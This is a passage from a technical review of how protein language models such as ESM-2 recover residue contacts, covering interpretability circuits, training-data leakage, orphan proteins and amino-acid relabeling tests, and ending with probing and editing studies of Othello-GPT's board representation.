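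### How much the model would have to store

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how many numbers each kind of lookup would need. They assume about 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256. Storing only the preferred amino acids at each position would take about 100 million numbers ($20{,}000\times256\times20$). A family of that length has $256\times255/2=32{,}640$ pairs of positions, with 400 couplings for each pair, so storing every coupling would take

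$$20{,}000\times32{,}640\times400\approx261\text{ billion}$$

numbers. This is far more than the 3 billion parameters of the ESM-2 model they tested. But most pairs of positions don't touch. If each position has four contacts, two with neighbours in the chain and two with distant positions, the total becomes

$$20{,}000\times256\times4\times400\approx8.2\text{ billion}$$

Zhang and colleagues give this product as 4 billion, which is about right if each contact is counted once rather than once for each of its two positions. They point out that 4 billion is close to the roughly 3 billion parameters at which ESM-2 models stop improving much.

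This agreement is suggestive at best, because the estimate assumes one parameter per coupling. In Thorstenson's tests, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2's Jacobian was almost as precise as the 3-billion-parameter version's. The smaller model has less than a sixth of the parameters that the estimate calls for, so it must compress the couplings. Zhang and colleagues see motifs shared between families as a clear way to do this. But a model could also summarise each table of 400 couplings by a few properties, such as charge and size, which would help just as much if the model stored whole families.

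### From short motifs to protein domains

Masking shows which parts of the input matter, but not what the network does with them. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, traced two of these jumps through the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. One protein was MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, and the other was TOP2, a yeast enzyme that untangles DNA. For two touching segments $R_1$ and $R_2$, they scored a partly masked sequence $X$ by

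$$m(X)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R_1}\sum_{j\in R_2}P(\text{contact}_{ij}\mid X)}{\sum_{i\in R_1}\sum_{j\in R_2}P(\text{contact}_{ij}\mid X_{\text{full}})}$$

Revealing two more amino acids in MetXA raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58, and revealing four more in TOP2 raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. Each protein therefore has two nearly identical inputs with very different outputs. The model recovers the contacts from the "clean" input but not from the "corrupted" one.

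Single activations are hard to interpret, partly because of superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Nainani and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Theirs covered eight layers of ESM-2 and expressed each vector of 1,280 numbers using at most 64 of 4,096 features.

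They then used activation patching to copy features from the corrupted run into the clean one. Let $a$ be one feature at one position in the sequence. Its effect is

$$\text{IE}(a)=m(X_{\text{clean}}\text{ with }a\text{ set to its corrupted value})-m(X_{\text{clean}})$$

A large negative effect means recovery depends on that feature at that position. There are about 13 million feature-position pairs, too many to test one by one, so Nainani and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and ranked the pairs. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked pairs that kept 70% of the clean score when all other pairs were fixed at their corrupted values. This set, called a circuit, had 2,401 pairs for MetXA (0.022% of the total) and 1,801 for TOP2 (0.015%).

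These percentages make the circuits look smaller than they are. At most 64 of the 4,096 features are active at any position, so over 98% of the pairs are zero in any one run. As a share of the active pairs, each circuit is closer to 1%. Also, fixing a pair at its corrupted value changes nothing if its clean value is the same, which must be common when the inputs differ by only two or four amino acids. The circuits explain the jump between the two inputs, but the full computation behind a contact may involve much more.

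In layer 4, many of the important features respond to simple motifs, often just one amino acid at a fixed distance. For example, one feature activates two positions before an isoleucine. In MetXA, it activates at position 131 only when the isoleucine at position 133 is visible. Between layers 8 and 16, many of the important features respond to particular domains, which are parts that recur across many proteins and usually fold as units. One feature in layer 12 responds to the alpha/beta-hydrolase fold, which MetXA has.

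The domain labels predicted feature activation well on other proteins. For at least 17 of the 23 labels that Nainani and colleagues tested, a random protein with the domain had more than a 95% chance of activating the feature more strongly than a random protein without it. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) also found features for both short motifs and structural domains.

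To test whether the motif features drive the domain features, Nainani and colleagues set one motif feature to its corrupted value and recorded how a later domain feature changed. In a new clean run, they set only the domain feature to this recorded value. Any change in recovery must therefore have come from the motif feature's effect on the domain feature. Several motif features affected recovery this way in both proteins, through the layer 12 hydrolase feature in MetXA and through one layer 16 feature for TOP2's own ATPase domain in TOP2. Nainani and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 detects short motifs first and that these control whether it recognises the domain.

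This looks more like looking up families than looking up segment pairs. But for MetXA, removing the layer 8 features for domains the protein doesn't have did about four times as much damage as removing the feature for its own domain. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The feature labels may instead be too narrow, since a feature that responds most strongly to one domain could be detecting a local arrangement that many domains share. That would fit the segment-pair explanation better, and Nainani and colleagues plan to check whether some domain features actually detect short motifs.

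A possible test would keep two touching segments and their neighbours but replace the rest of the protein with sequence from an unrelated family. The predicted contact should weaken if the prediction depends on identifying one family for the whole protein, and survive if it depends on the segment pair.

The circuit evidence comes from just two proteins, which the researchers selected because they show the jump in this version of ESM-2. Many important features have no label, including those in 42 of the 50 feature-position pairs needed in MetXA's layer 12. Of the 316 strongest links in MetXA, only 28 connect two labelled features.

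Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. A sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations exactly, so researchers add the difference back as an error term that they can't interpret. Nainani and colleagues set every layer 8 feature to its corrupted value and kept only the clean error term. Recovery was still 0.255 for MetXA (target 0.40) and 0.59 for TOP2 (target 0.60), so for TOP2 the error term alone was almost enough to reach the target.

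### Charge and distance in the folding trunk

ESMFold predicts structures by passing ESM-2's activations through a folding trunk, a stack of 48 blocks that was trained on known structures and keeps a separate vector for every pair of positions. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured what the trunk adds by training a probe to tell contacts from other pairs. Using ESM-2's final vectors for the two positions, the probe scored a random contact higher than a random non-contact 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding features from the trunk raised this to 95.4%.

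The low first figure shows that the trunk makes contacts much easier to read, and that an error in ESMFold's output need not come from ESM-2. ESM-2 may still contain contact information, because the probe couldn't read the attention maps, where Rao and colleagues found the contacts.

Evidence also suggests that folding trunks use something like physics. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied the trunks of ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold2. They found a direction in the activations that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids. Using this direction, they moved the activations of one of two neighbouring helices towards positive charge and those of the other towards negative. In all three models, this turned some helical regions into hairpins, in which two strands lie side by side. In ESMFold, giving both strands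 of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 Å further apart. These edits worked mainly in the early blocks. In later blocks, the vectors for pairs of positions encoded distances, and editing those distances could also produce hairpins.

It is therefore too strong to say that the complete structure predictors use no physics. The trunks may have learned the rule about opposite charges from statistics of known structures, but unlike a stored table of contacts, that rule can apply to proteins from any family. The evidence is limited to short structures of about 12 to 25 amino acids, and the models had low confidence in the structures that patching produced. Lu and colleagues also edited the trunks and not the language model, so their results provide little evidence about ESM-2.

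## Where protein contact recovery breaks down

Most of these contact scores come from proteins with many known relatives, and ESM-2's training data probably included some of those relatives or the proteins themselves. To see how much this matters, Thorstenson reran the readouts on proteins that are unlikely to have been in the training data.

The new proteins came from CAMEO, a project that tests prediction programs on recently solved structures. Thorstenson started with 553 structures from September 2022 onwards, later than ESM-2's training data, and removed every protein with a close match in UniRef50, the sequence database that ESM-2 learned from. A match counted as close if at least 50% of the amino acids were identical over at least 80% of the protein. 56 proteins remained, and 39 of those had at least 75 amino acids. Thorstenson used ten of the 39 to choose attention heads and the other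 29 for the test.

For the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, precision at $L/2$ fell from 0.733 on the older proteins to 0.369 on the new ones with the categorical Jacobian, and from 0.762 to 0.459 with the average of ten heads. Nearly half of the pairs that the heads ranked highest on the new proteins were still real contacts, far more than expected by chance.

The readout probably didn't cause most of the drop. Thorstenson reselected the ten heads on the new proteins, so a change in which heads encode the contacts can't alone explain it. Contact recovery with the Jacobian, which has no fitted parts, fell even further.

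Thorstenson treats the 30 to 36 points as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data inflated the earlier scores, because the new proteins may also be harder. The filter may have made them harder by keeping only proteins without a close match in a very large database. Even a model that had memorised nothing, but had learned each family's couplings from its members, would do worse on proteins with few relatives. Running a classical alignment method on the same 29 proteins would help show how much evolutionary information was available for them. The 8 Å limit is also measured between different atoms in the two sets, which could shift the scores a little.

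The filter can also miss structural similarity, because two proteins can share a fold with far less than 50% of their amino acids in common. ESM-2 may therefore still have trained on proteins with the same fold as some of the 29.

### Changing only the overlap

Controlling what a model trains on is a cleaner way to measure the effect of overlap. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (ICML 2026) divided a large collection of proteins into training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology between them. It trained several models with the same architecture and amount of computation, varying only how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test set.

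The models scored substantially higher on the test set when it overlapped more with their training data. But their training loss, the quality of their predictions on validation proteins, and their validation performance on the final task barely changed. The extra overlap had therefore improved results on the overlapping proteins without making the models better in general, and none of the routine checks would have revealed this.

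The task was to find and label domains, not to predict contacts, so the effect may differ in size in Thorstenson's test. The effect also occurs in other tasks. *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, the source of Thorstenson's filter, tested predictions of how well proteins withstand heat, comparing an ordinary data split with one that keeps test proteins unlike the pretraining data. Thorstenson cites it as finding that the ordinary split inflated performance by 11.1 percentage points.

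### Orphan proteins

Biologists call proteins with no recognisable relatives outside a small group of species orphans. They make up 5% to 30% of the proteins in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Some orphans descend from known families but have changed too much to be recognised, and others arose recently from DNA that did not previously code for a protein.

In *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins*, Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues (2026) studied 8,974 groups of orphan proteins from root-knot nematodes, a genus of worms that attack crops. They used AlphaFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold to predict structures for these proteins and for others from the same worms that do have relatives elsewhere. For AlphaFold2, they aligned the versions of each protein found in these worms.

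All three programs had low average confidence scores for the orphans, below 70 out of 100, and ESMFold's was the lowest. Where confidence was low, the programs also tended to predict different overall shapes. Their predictions of secondary structure, meaning which stretches of the chain form helices and strands, were more consistent. AlphaFold2, ESMFold and another protein model, ProtT5, gave matching predictions for 65–75% of positions in orphans, compared with 85–90% in other proteins.

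Secondary structure depends largely on nearby amino acids, while the overall fold depends on contacts between distant ones. Seçkin and colleagues conclude that the programs still capture some local regularities in unfamiliar proteins but can't predict the long-range arrangement without evolutionary information. This fits the lookup hypotheses better than it fits the idea that these programs have learned enough physics to fold any chain.

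Seçkin and colleagues found the same results when they compared orphans, which are short, with other proteins of similar length. Low confidence would be correct if orphans lacked a fixed shape, but two disorder predictors that do not rely on protein language models showed no significant difference between orphans and other proteins. A third, which uses ESM's representations, predicted more disorder in orphans, but that result may come from how ESM represents unfamiliar sequences.

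The main limitation is that nobody has measured the structures of these orphan proteins. Agreement between the three programs is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three were trained on the same kind of known structures and could share an error. Their reported confidence was at least low for the orphans, whereas it was fairly high for implausible shapes they predicted for the spliced variants.

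Programs can still predict a protein's structure accurately when it has no known relatives, though this is harder. *GhostFold* tested programs including ESMFold and OmegaFold on 36 natural proteins that have no known relatives but do have measured structures. At least one program predicted an accurate structure for 24 of them, but none did for the other 12. The GhostFold program, which gives AlphaFold2 an alignment of artificial relatives, generally came closer to the measured structures than its competitors did.

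Results from different studies of orphan proteins are hard to compare because the studies define "orphan" differently. *Assessing structure and disorder prediction tools for de novo emerged proteins* notes that the original tests of OmegaFold, ESMFold and RGN2 each searched for relatives to a different depth. A deeper search may find relatives of a protein that another study counted as an orphan.

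These tests also don't show whether ESMFold's low confidence comes from ESM-2 or from the folding trunk. *Quantifying uncertainty in protein representations across models and tasks* suggests that ESM-2 contributes to it. In a two-dimensional map of ESM-2's representations, the real proteins with the lowest quality scores fell in the same region as random sequences. Such maps can distort distances, but if the trunk receives nearly the same input for a real protein as for a random sequence, that input contains little information for predicting the protein's structure.

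### Distant relatives

A protein can have relatives that are hard to recognise. Kabir, Moldwin and colleagues (2024), in *In the twilight zone of protein sequence homology*, asked whether language models can match proteins that share an ancestor and a general structure but have very different sequences. They took the final-layer vector of every amino acid in a protein and averaged them into one vector $p_i$. They then ranked the other proteins by cosine similarity,

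$$\cos(p_i,p_j)=\frac{p_i\cdot p_j}{\lVert p_i\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They left out each protein's close family, so that only distant relatives counted as correct matches.

Kabir and colleagues repeated the test on smaller and smaller databases, each with a stricter limit on how similar any two sequences could be. ESM-1b's top match was a true distant relative 76% of the time when the limit was 95% identity, and 49% of the time when it was 10%. That was still far better than a random pick, which would have been right less than 1% of the time, since a typical protein had about 21 distant relatives among nearly 6,800 candidates.

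Measures that use the whole ranking fell less. AUROC, the probability that a true relative ranks above an unrelated protein, fell by an average of 7.6% across the models. ProtT5, the best model on this measure, dropped from 96% to 92%. HHblits, an older program that compares alignments, beat all the language models on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but did worse than the best of them on AUROC.

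Kabir and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned enough about structure to recognise related proteins when their sequences show little sign of the relationship. Their readout may be part of the problem, because it averages over positions, which discards most of the information about which parts of a protein depend on each other. A model can therefore do badly on their tests and still encode contacts well. ESM-2 did worse than ESM-1b on every measure they used, although Thorstenson recovered contacts more accurately from ESM-2 than from ESM-1b.

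The test also measures how much two proteins differ from each other, not how much either differs from the training data. ESM-2's training data may include both proteins, along with hundreds of close relatives of each.

### Composition as a shortcut

Another problem with comparing averaged vectors is that two proteins can look alike just because they contain similar amounts of each amino acid, as members of a family often do. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested this by shuffling sequences, which keeps each protein's composition but randomizes the order of its amino acids. The study compared similarity within families with similarity between families, for six families and four models, including ESM-2.

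At each layer, the separation between families for shuffled sequences closely followed that for real ones, and often matched or exceeded it. Shuffling disrupts motifs and structure but keeps amino acid composition, so much of the separation in these averaged representations comes from composition alone. Composition may also explain some of the success in Kabir and colleagues' test, since they compared averaged vectors too.

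The control doesn't undermine the contact results. Composition can't reveal whether position 40 touches position 210, because every reordering of the chain has the same composition. The control shows that this way of comparing representations hardly reflects information about motifs, but the models may still have that information.

Newer general-purpose language models did much better on a shuffling control that examined their answers instead of their internal vectors. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) had models name the domains in a protein from its sequence. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned a domain to only 1 of 60 shuffled sequences, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon assigned a domain to none. The older Claude Opus 4.6 assigned one to 28.

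The three newer models still predicted a helix that crosses a cell membrane in 12, 15 and 15 of the 60 shuffled sequences. These may not all be mistakes, because such a helix mainly requires a run of water-avoiding amino acids, which shuffling can produce by chance. On proteins from 15 obscure families, Fable 5.2 identified the right family for eight, Opus 5.5 for three and Neon for none. A model can therefore be good at rejecting sequences that belong to no family and still fail to recognise rare families.

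### Renaming the amino acids

In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar renamed the 20 amino acids consistently throughout a protein family. This preserves every relation between positions, whereas shuffling a protein destroys those relations and keeps only its composition.

Suppose a renaming turns every lysine into leucine and every aspartate into glycine. Family members that had lysine at position 40 and aspartate at position 210 now have leucine and glycine there. The two positions vary together exactly as before, so a method that uses only covariation between positions should find the same contacts.

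For the inverse covariance method, this is easy to prove. Let $Y$ be the one-hot table of the alignment, with 20 columns for each position. The renaming reorders the 20 columns within each position in the same way, so the new table is $YQ$, where $Q$ is a permutation matrix and $Q^\top Q=I$. The covariance matrix changes from $C$ to $Q^\top CQ$. With $\lambda$ as the small number added to the diagonal, the new couplings are

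$$W^\pi=-\left(Q^\top CQ+\lambda I\right)^{-1}=-\left(Q^\top(C+\lambda I)Q\right)^{-1}=Q^\top WQ$$

The second step works because $\lambda I=Q^\top(\lambda I)Q$. Each pair of positions therefore keeps the same 400 couplings in a different order. The Frobenius norm depends only on the sum of their squares, so reordering them doesn't change it. Average product correction uses only these norms, so the contact map is identical.

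The proof requires $\lambda$ to be the same for every amino acid and gaps to have their own symbol. Batra and Keluskar also prove the result for a Potts model fitted by the usual method. In practice, the fitted model returned the same top pairs when fitting started from zero, and 97% of them on ubiquitin when it started from random values.

The next measurement was overlap, the share of a model's $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs that are still among its $L/2$ highest after the amino acids are renamed. A random renaming changes all 20 amino acids. A renaming within groups exchanges only chemically similar ones, such as lysine with arginine or aspartate with glutamate, and it changes 15 because the other five have no partner.

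| Model | Random renaming | Renaming within groups | Proteins or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 | 9 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 | 4 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | 0.056 | 0.414 | 3 |
| Potts model (inverse covariance) | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |

The language model MSA Transformer takes a whole alignment as input, while ESM-2 and AMPLIFY take a single protein. ESM-2's score of 0.015 is no better than chance, which is about 0.02 for a protein such as ubiquitin. Even swapping two randomly chosen amino acids reduced ESM-2's overlap to 0.702.

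The two columns aren't quite comparable, because one renaming changes 20 amino acids and the other 15. But the difference is just as clear when both change ten. ESM-2 kept 0.100 of its contacts under random renaming and 0.684 under renaming within groups.

The Jacobian isn't responsible for the failure either. ESM-2's supervised contact head kept 0.028 of its contacts under random renaming and 0.793 under renaming within groups. Random renaming also made ESM-2 much worse at predicting the effects of mutations. Across 11 sets of laboratory measurements, its rank correlation with the measured effects fell by an average of 0.52, compared with 0.19 under renaming within groups.

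### Controls, model size and two proteins

Batra and Keluskar found that in cytochrome c, a protein of 104 amino acids, contact recovery depended on which amino acids were substituted, even when the same positions changed. Renaming within groups changed 76 positions and kept 0.699 of ESM-2's contacts. Random replacements at the same 76 positions kept only 0.013, whether or not they were drawn from the protein's own composition.

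The number of changed positions therefore can't explain the difference. But the control changes two things at once, since the random replacements were neither chemically similar nor consistent. A useful second control would replace each amino acid with a similar one independently at each position, so that one lysine becomes arginine and another stays the same. If ESM-2 also recovered the contacts on those sequences, its tolerance of renaming within groups would just be tolerance of the mild mutations that occur in any protein family, and consistency would be irrelevant.

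Larger models did not do better under random renaming. On four proteins, overlap was 0.042 for ESM-2 with 8 million parameters and 0.035 with 3 billion. Overlap did rise with size when renaming stayed within groups, so larger models seem to use chemical similarity more but depend no less on the letters.

Overlap only compares a model's maps with each other, so a drop could mean that one poor map changed into another. Batra and Keluskar ruled this out for ubiquitin, whose structure is known. Under random renaming, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 (28 of 38 pairs correct) to 0.053 (2 of 38). The inverse covariance method got 12 pairs right with and without renaming, a precision of 0.316. That is a weak baseline, since a fitted Potts model reached 0.515 on a slightly shorter part of the same protein, but ESM-2's precision after renaming was far below both.

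Protein G, which is 56 amino acids long, is an exception to the pattern for chemical groups. Renaming all 15 groupable amino acid types within their groups kept 0.675 of ESM-2's contacts on ubiquitin but only 0.071 on protein G, hardly better than random renaming. Staying within the groups did help on protein G when only six or ten types were renamed. Renaming within groups therefore preserves some contact maps much better than others, a difference that is lost in the average of 0.655 over nine proteins.

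Batra and Keluskar also suggest that ESM-2 treats amino acids as either in the same group or not, rather than as more or less similar. Their evidence is that when all 20 amino acids were renamed, a standard measure of how much two amino acids differ predicted the overlap poorly, with correlations of −0.43 on ubiquitin and −0.11 on protein G. But full random renaming leaves almost no overlap on any protein, so there was very little variation for any measure to predict.

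### Whether the sequences are just too strange

An obvious objection is that renamed proteins look like nothing in nature, so any model trained on natural proteins would fail on them. Batra and Keluskar respond by measuring how strange the sequences are to ESM-2. They average the log-probability that it gives to the amino acids in a sequence $x$, and calculate how much this falls after a renaming $\pi$:

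$$\Delta_{LL}=LL(x)-LL(\pi(x))$$

ESM-2's overlap tended to be lower for sequences with a larger fall in probability, with a correlation of −0.70. But under random renaming, the fall levelled off after six amino acids had changed, while overlap kept dropping, from 0.354 with six changed to 0.015 with all 20. Under renaming within groups, the sequences kept becoming less probable, but ESM-2 kept most of its contacts. Predicting overlap from the kind of renaming as well as the fall in probability raised the share of variation explained from 49% to 62%.

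This shows that the change in probability doesn't fully account for the lost contacts. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't account for them, because probability may be a poor measure of unfamiliarity for such strange sequences. When a sequence contains no patterns that a model has learned, the model tends to predict amino acids from their general frequencies, and its score can't get much worse after that. The levelling off may therefore mean that the measure had reached its limit. The model's input also included each amino acid being scored, so some of its score may have come from copying.

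Different proteins are also hard to compare. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* found that models give systematically higher probabilities to proteins from some species, largely because the databases contain more sequences from those species. A protein from one of them starts with a higher score, so the same renaming may lower its score more and appear to make it more unfamiliar to the model.

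### Stored coevolution would fail too

Batra and Keluskar call the effect alphabet anchoring, and conclude that accurate contact maps do not prove that a model computes contacts through coevolution. This is compatible with the conclusion Zhang and colleagues drew from the Jacobian, that ESM-2 stores coevolutionary statistics, because a model that stores such statistics under the ordinary letters could still fail the renaming test.

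A program that works by family lookup derives every contact it predicts from coevolution. It predicts the right contacts for ubiquitin because it selects the ubiquitin family. When it is given renamed ubiquitin, it finds no good match, so it selects a family more or less at random and predicts the wrong contacts.

The failure comes from having to choose which couplings to use. A single Potts model fitted to ubiquitin's original family would pass the test if its contacts were read with the Jacobian, because its couplings stay fixed. Looking up couplings by segment would fail in the same way as looking them up by family, because renaming changes the segments.

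This account explains why renaming within groups does less damage. Similar amino acids often replace each other in real families, so the renamed protein may still resemble its relatives closely enough for the program to choose correctly. The account could also explain the protein G result, if ESM-2 still recognised ubiquitin after the renaming but not protein G. The sudden jumps in the masking experiments suggest that recognition can change abruptly, though nobody has tested this on renamed proteins.

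A model based on physics would also fail, so the test can't show whether the networks use physics or lookup. It does show that their method of finding contacts depends on the identities of the amino acids.

That possibility was never very plausible for ESM-2, which takes only one sequence as input and so has no columns to compare. It could pass only by recognising the renamed protein as a coded version of a known one. This might be possible in principle, because renaming preserves the pattern of repeated letters, but nothing in ESM-2's training rewards learning to do it.

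The Potts model also has an advantage because Batra and Keluskar refit it to each renamed alignment, while ESM-2 keeps the weights it learned under the ordinary letters. The equivalent test would be to rename ESM-2's whole training set and train it again. They did not do this, but they acknowledge that such a model might pass. It almost certainly would, because an untrained network represents each letter as a row in a table of random starting vectors. If the researcher reorders the rows and the corresponding outputs to match the renaming, training proceeds exactly as before and produces the same contact maps.

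MSA Transformer is a fairer comparison because it reads the renamed alignment itself, so it has the same information about how columns vary together as the Potts model. It still kept only 0.147 of its contacts under random renaming, while the Potts model kept all of them. Since missing information can't explain this failure, the network must depend on particular letters even when the contacts can be inferred without them.

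Using MSA Transformer only partly removes the imbalance over refitting. Batra and Keluskar say it does so because neither it nor the Potts model is retrained, but the Potts model's couplings are estimated from the renamed alignment, while MSA Transformer's weights still come from training on ordinary proteins. MSA Transformer may have learned to detect covariation between oppositely charged amino acids, for example, but miss the same pattern between leucine and glycine. It would then still be using coevolution, but in a way that depends on which letters covary.

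The evidence comes from few proteins. The nine in the ESM-2 test each have a single domain and between 51 and 164 amino acids. Only ubiquitin and protein G had sequences that exactly matched a measured structure. Batra and Keluskar did not test families with few members, for which a model might have to rely on different information. They also grouped the amino acids in only one way.

They did not train a new probe on renamed proteins either, so it is unclear whether the contacts disappear from the activations or remain in a form that the existing readouts can't detect. If ESM-2 no longer recognises the family, a new probe should find little. If the probe recovered contacts on renamed proteins from families outside its training set, ESM-2 would be encoding more than its outputs show.

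## Recovering the Othello board from move lists

A short program can work out the correct Othello board after any list of moves, so researchers can check a model's prediction of the board. They often can't check a prediction for an unfamiliar protein, because nobody has measured its structure.

The games in Othello-GPT's main training set are random, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, which the list of moves doesn't record.

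Li and colleagues label rows with letters and columns with numbers. A game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White replies with C6, which puts D5 on a diagonal between white discs on C6 and E4, so it turns white again. Black's legal moves are now C7, D6, E3 and F4. If D5 had stayed black, D6 would be illegal, while B7 and F3 would be legal.

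After the moves C5 and C6, the disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but D5 can't appear in any move list because the four centre squares start full. Looking up who played on a square therefore isn't enough to find its colour. The network has to combine the effects of moves elsewhere, and each effect depends on the colours of other discs at the time.

### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained one network on their 20 million random games and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first network, 5.17% for the second, and 93.29% for an untrained network. Because the championship network had less than 1% as many games to train on, the gap between the two trained networks doesn't show that championship games are harder to learn from.

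The network trained without any games that open with C5 had an error rate of 0.02%, so it can't have relied on stored games. But this is a limited test of unfamiliar boards, because the remaining training games still include C5 as a later move and almost certainly include every short line of discs that can make a move legal. A network that had learned only separate rules for such lines would also pass.

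Linear probes did badly. Asked whether each square was black, white or empty, they were wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the network trained on random games, compared with 26.7% at best on an untrained one. Li and colleagues then tried a probe with one hidden layer,

$$p(x)=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_1\operatorname{ReLU}(W_2x)\bigr)$$

which brought the error down to 1.7%. On the championship network its best error was 9.4%. The same kind of probe was still wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, which is some evidence that it didn't just compute the board itself. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board, but nonlinearly.

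### Editing the board

Li and colleagues changed this encoding to test whether the network uses it. Suppose a white disc is on E6, and the researcher wants the moves that would be legal if the disc were black.

1. Run the network on the partial game and use the probe to read the board $B$ from the activations at the last move.
2. Choose a target board $B'$ that differs from $B$ only at E6.
3. At a chosen layer, adjust the activation vector $x$ in small steps towards one that the probe reads as $B'$:

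$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the probe's error when the correct answer is $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed.
4. Run the next layer. It draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board, so it may partly restore the white disc. Edit its output the same way, and repeat through the last layer.
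5. Take the $N$ squares with the highest probability, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$. Count the illegal squares among them and the legal squares they leave out.

On 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Each illegal square in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so a case with any errors has at least two. At least 94% of these cases therefore had none. On another 1,000 positions that legal play can't reach, the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

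This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses the encoded board to choose its moves. The results on unreachable positions also show that its later layers can apply the rules to boards that no training game could have produced. But the researchers created those boards by editing the activations, and the move lists were ordinary. The experiment therefore tests the step from board to legal moves. It doesn't test whether the network computes the right board from an unusual move list, which tests with forced detours address more directly. Each edit changed only one square, so most lines on an unreachable board were still familiar.

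Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered for the network trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

### Mine and yours

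*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) shows that a linear probe can recover the board if each disc is labelled "mine" when it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" when it belongs to the opponent. With these labels, the best linear probe got 99.6% of squares right. With the labels "black" and "white", a linear probe got 75.0% right and a nonlinear one got 98.7%.

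A little arithmetic explains the difference. For one disc, let $m$ be $+1$ if it is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is then

$$c=m\,t$$

with $+1$ for black. If the activations contain $m$ and $t$ as separate features, a linear probe can add them but can't multiply them, and no weighted sum of the two separates black from white. Such a probe can still find the empty squares and guess the other colours. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so guessing on the remaining 47% would give an error of about 23.5%. Their linear probes had errors between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer.

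Editing became simpler too. If $w$ is the probe's direction for the desired state of a square, Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of it at every layer:

$$x'=x+\alpha w$$

This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc, about the same as the older method's 0.12. When they erased a disc, it left 0.02, compared with the older method's 0.11.

The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a network that labels discs "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of the rule, instead of the two it would need if it labeled them black and white. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

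A failed probe counts against one description of the hidden state but leaves others open. Li and colleagues' linear probes alone would have led researchers to conclude that Othello-GPT hardly encodes the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They give the example of a network that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which is a nonlinear encoding of distance but a linear encoding of the squared distance in Newton's law of gravity. Researchers can't choose new labels without limit, because elaborate enough labels could themselves perform the computation credited to the network. The change of labels for Othello is simple, because it only requires knowing whose turn it is.

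Nanda and colleagues' probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of the three states of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for parts that these directions share. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each state. It turns the activations $h$ into a matrix $B(h)$ and scores state $c$ on square $s$ as

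$$\ell_{s,c}=r_s^\top B(h)\,f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, it was still about 99% accurate. Edits based on it produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

The new probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate directions, but most of that saving would arise in any network because choosing among three states takes only two directions per square. Adding the same amount to all three scores does not change which state is chosen. The evidence for shared structure is the modest reduction from 64 to 52 dimensions for the squares and the arrangement of the square vectors, which reflects the rows and columns of the board.

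### Many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network works out the board from the moves by using many independent rules for small parts of the board instead of one compact procedure. They traced one rule through the first two layers. If the opponent has just played A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. It also wrongly applies the rule when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, but later layers correct the mistake.

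More of their evidence concerns how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. In the corner A1, 18 lines of discs can make a move legal, with six possible lengths in each of three directions. Othello has 1,036 such patterns in total. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other squares.

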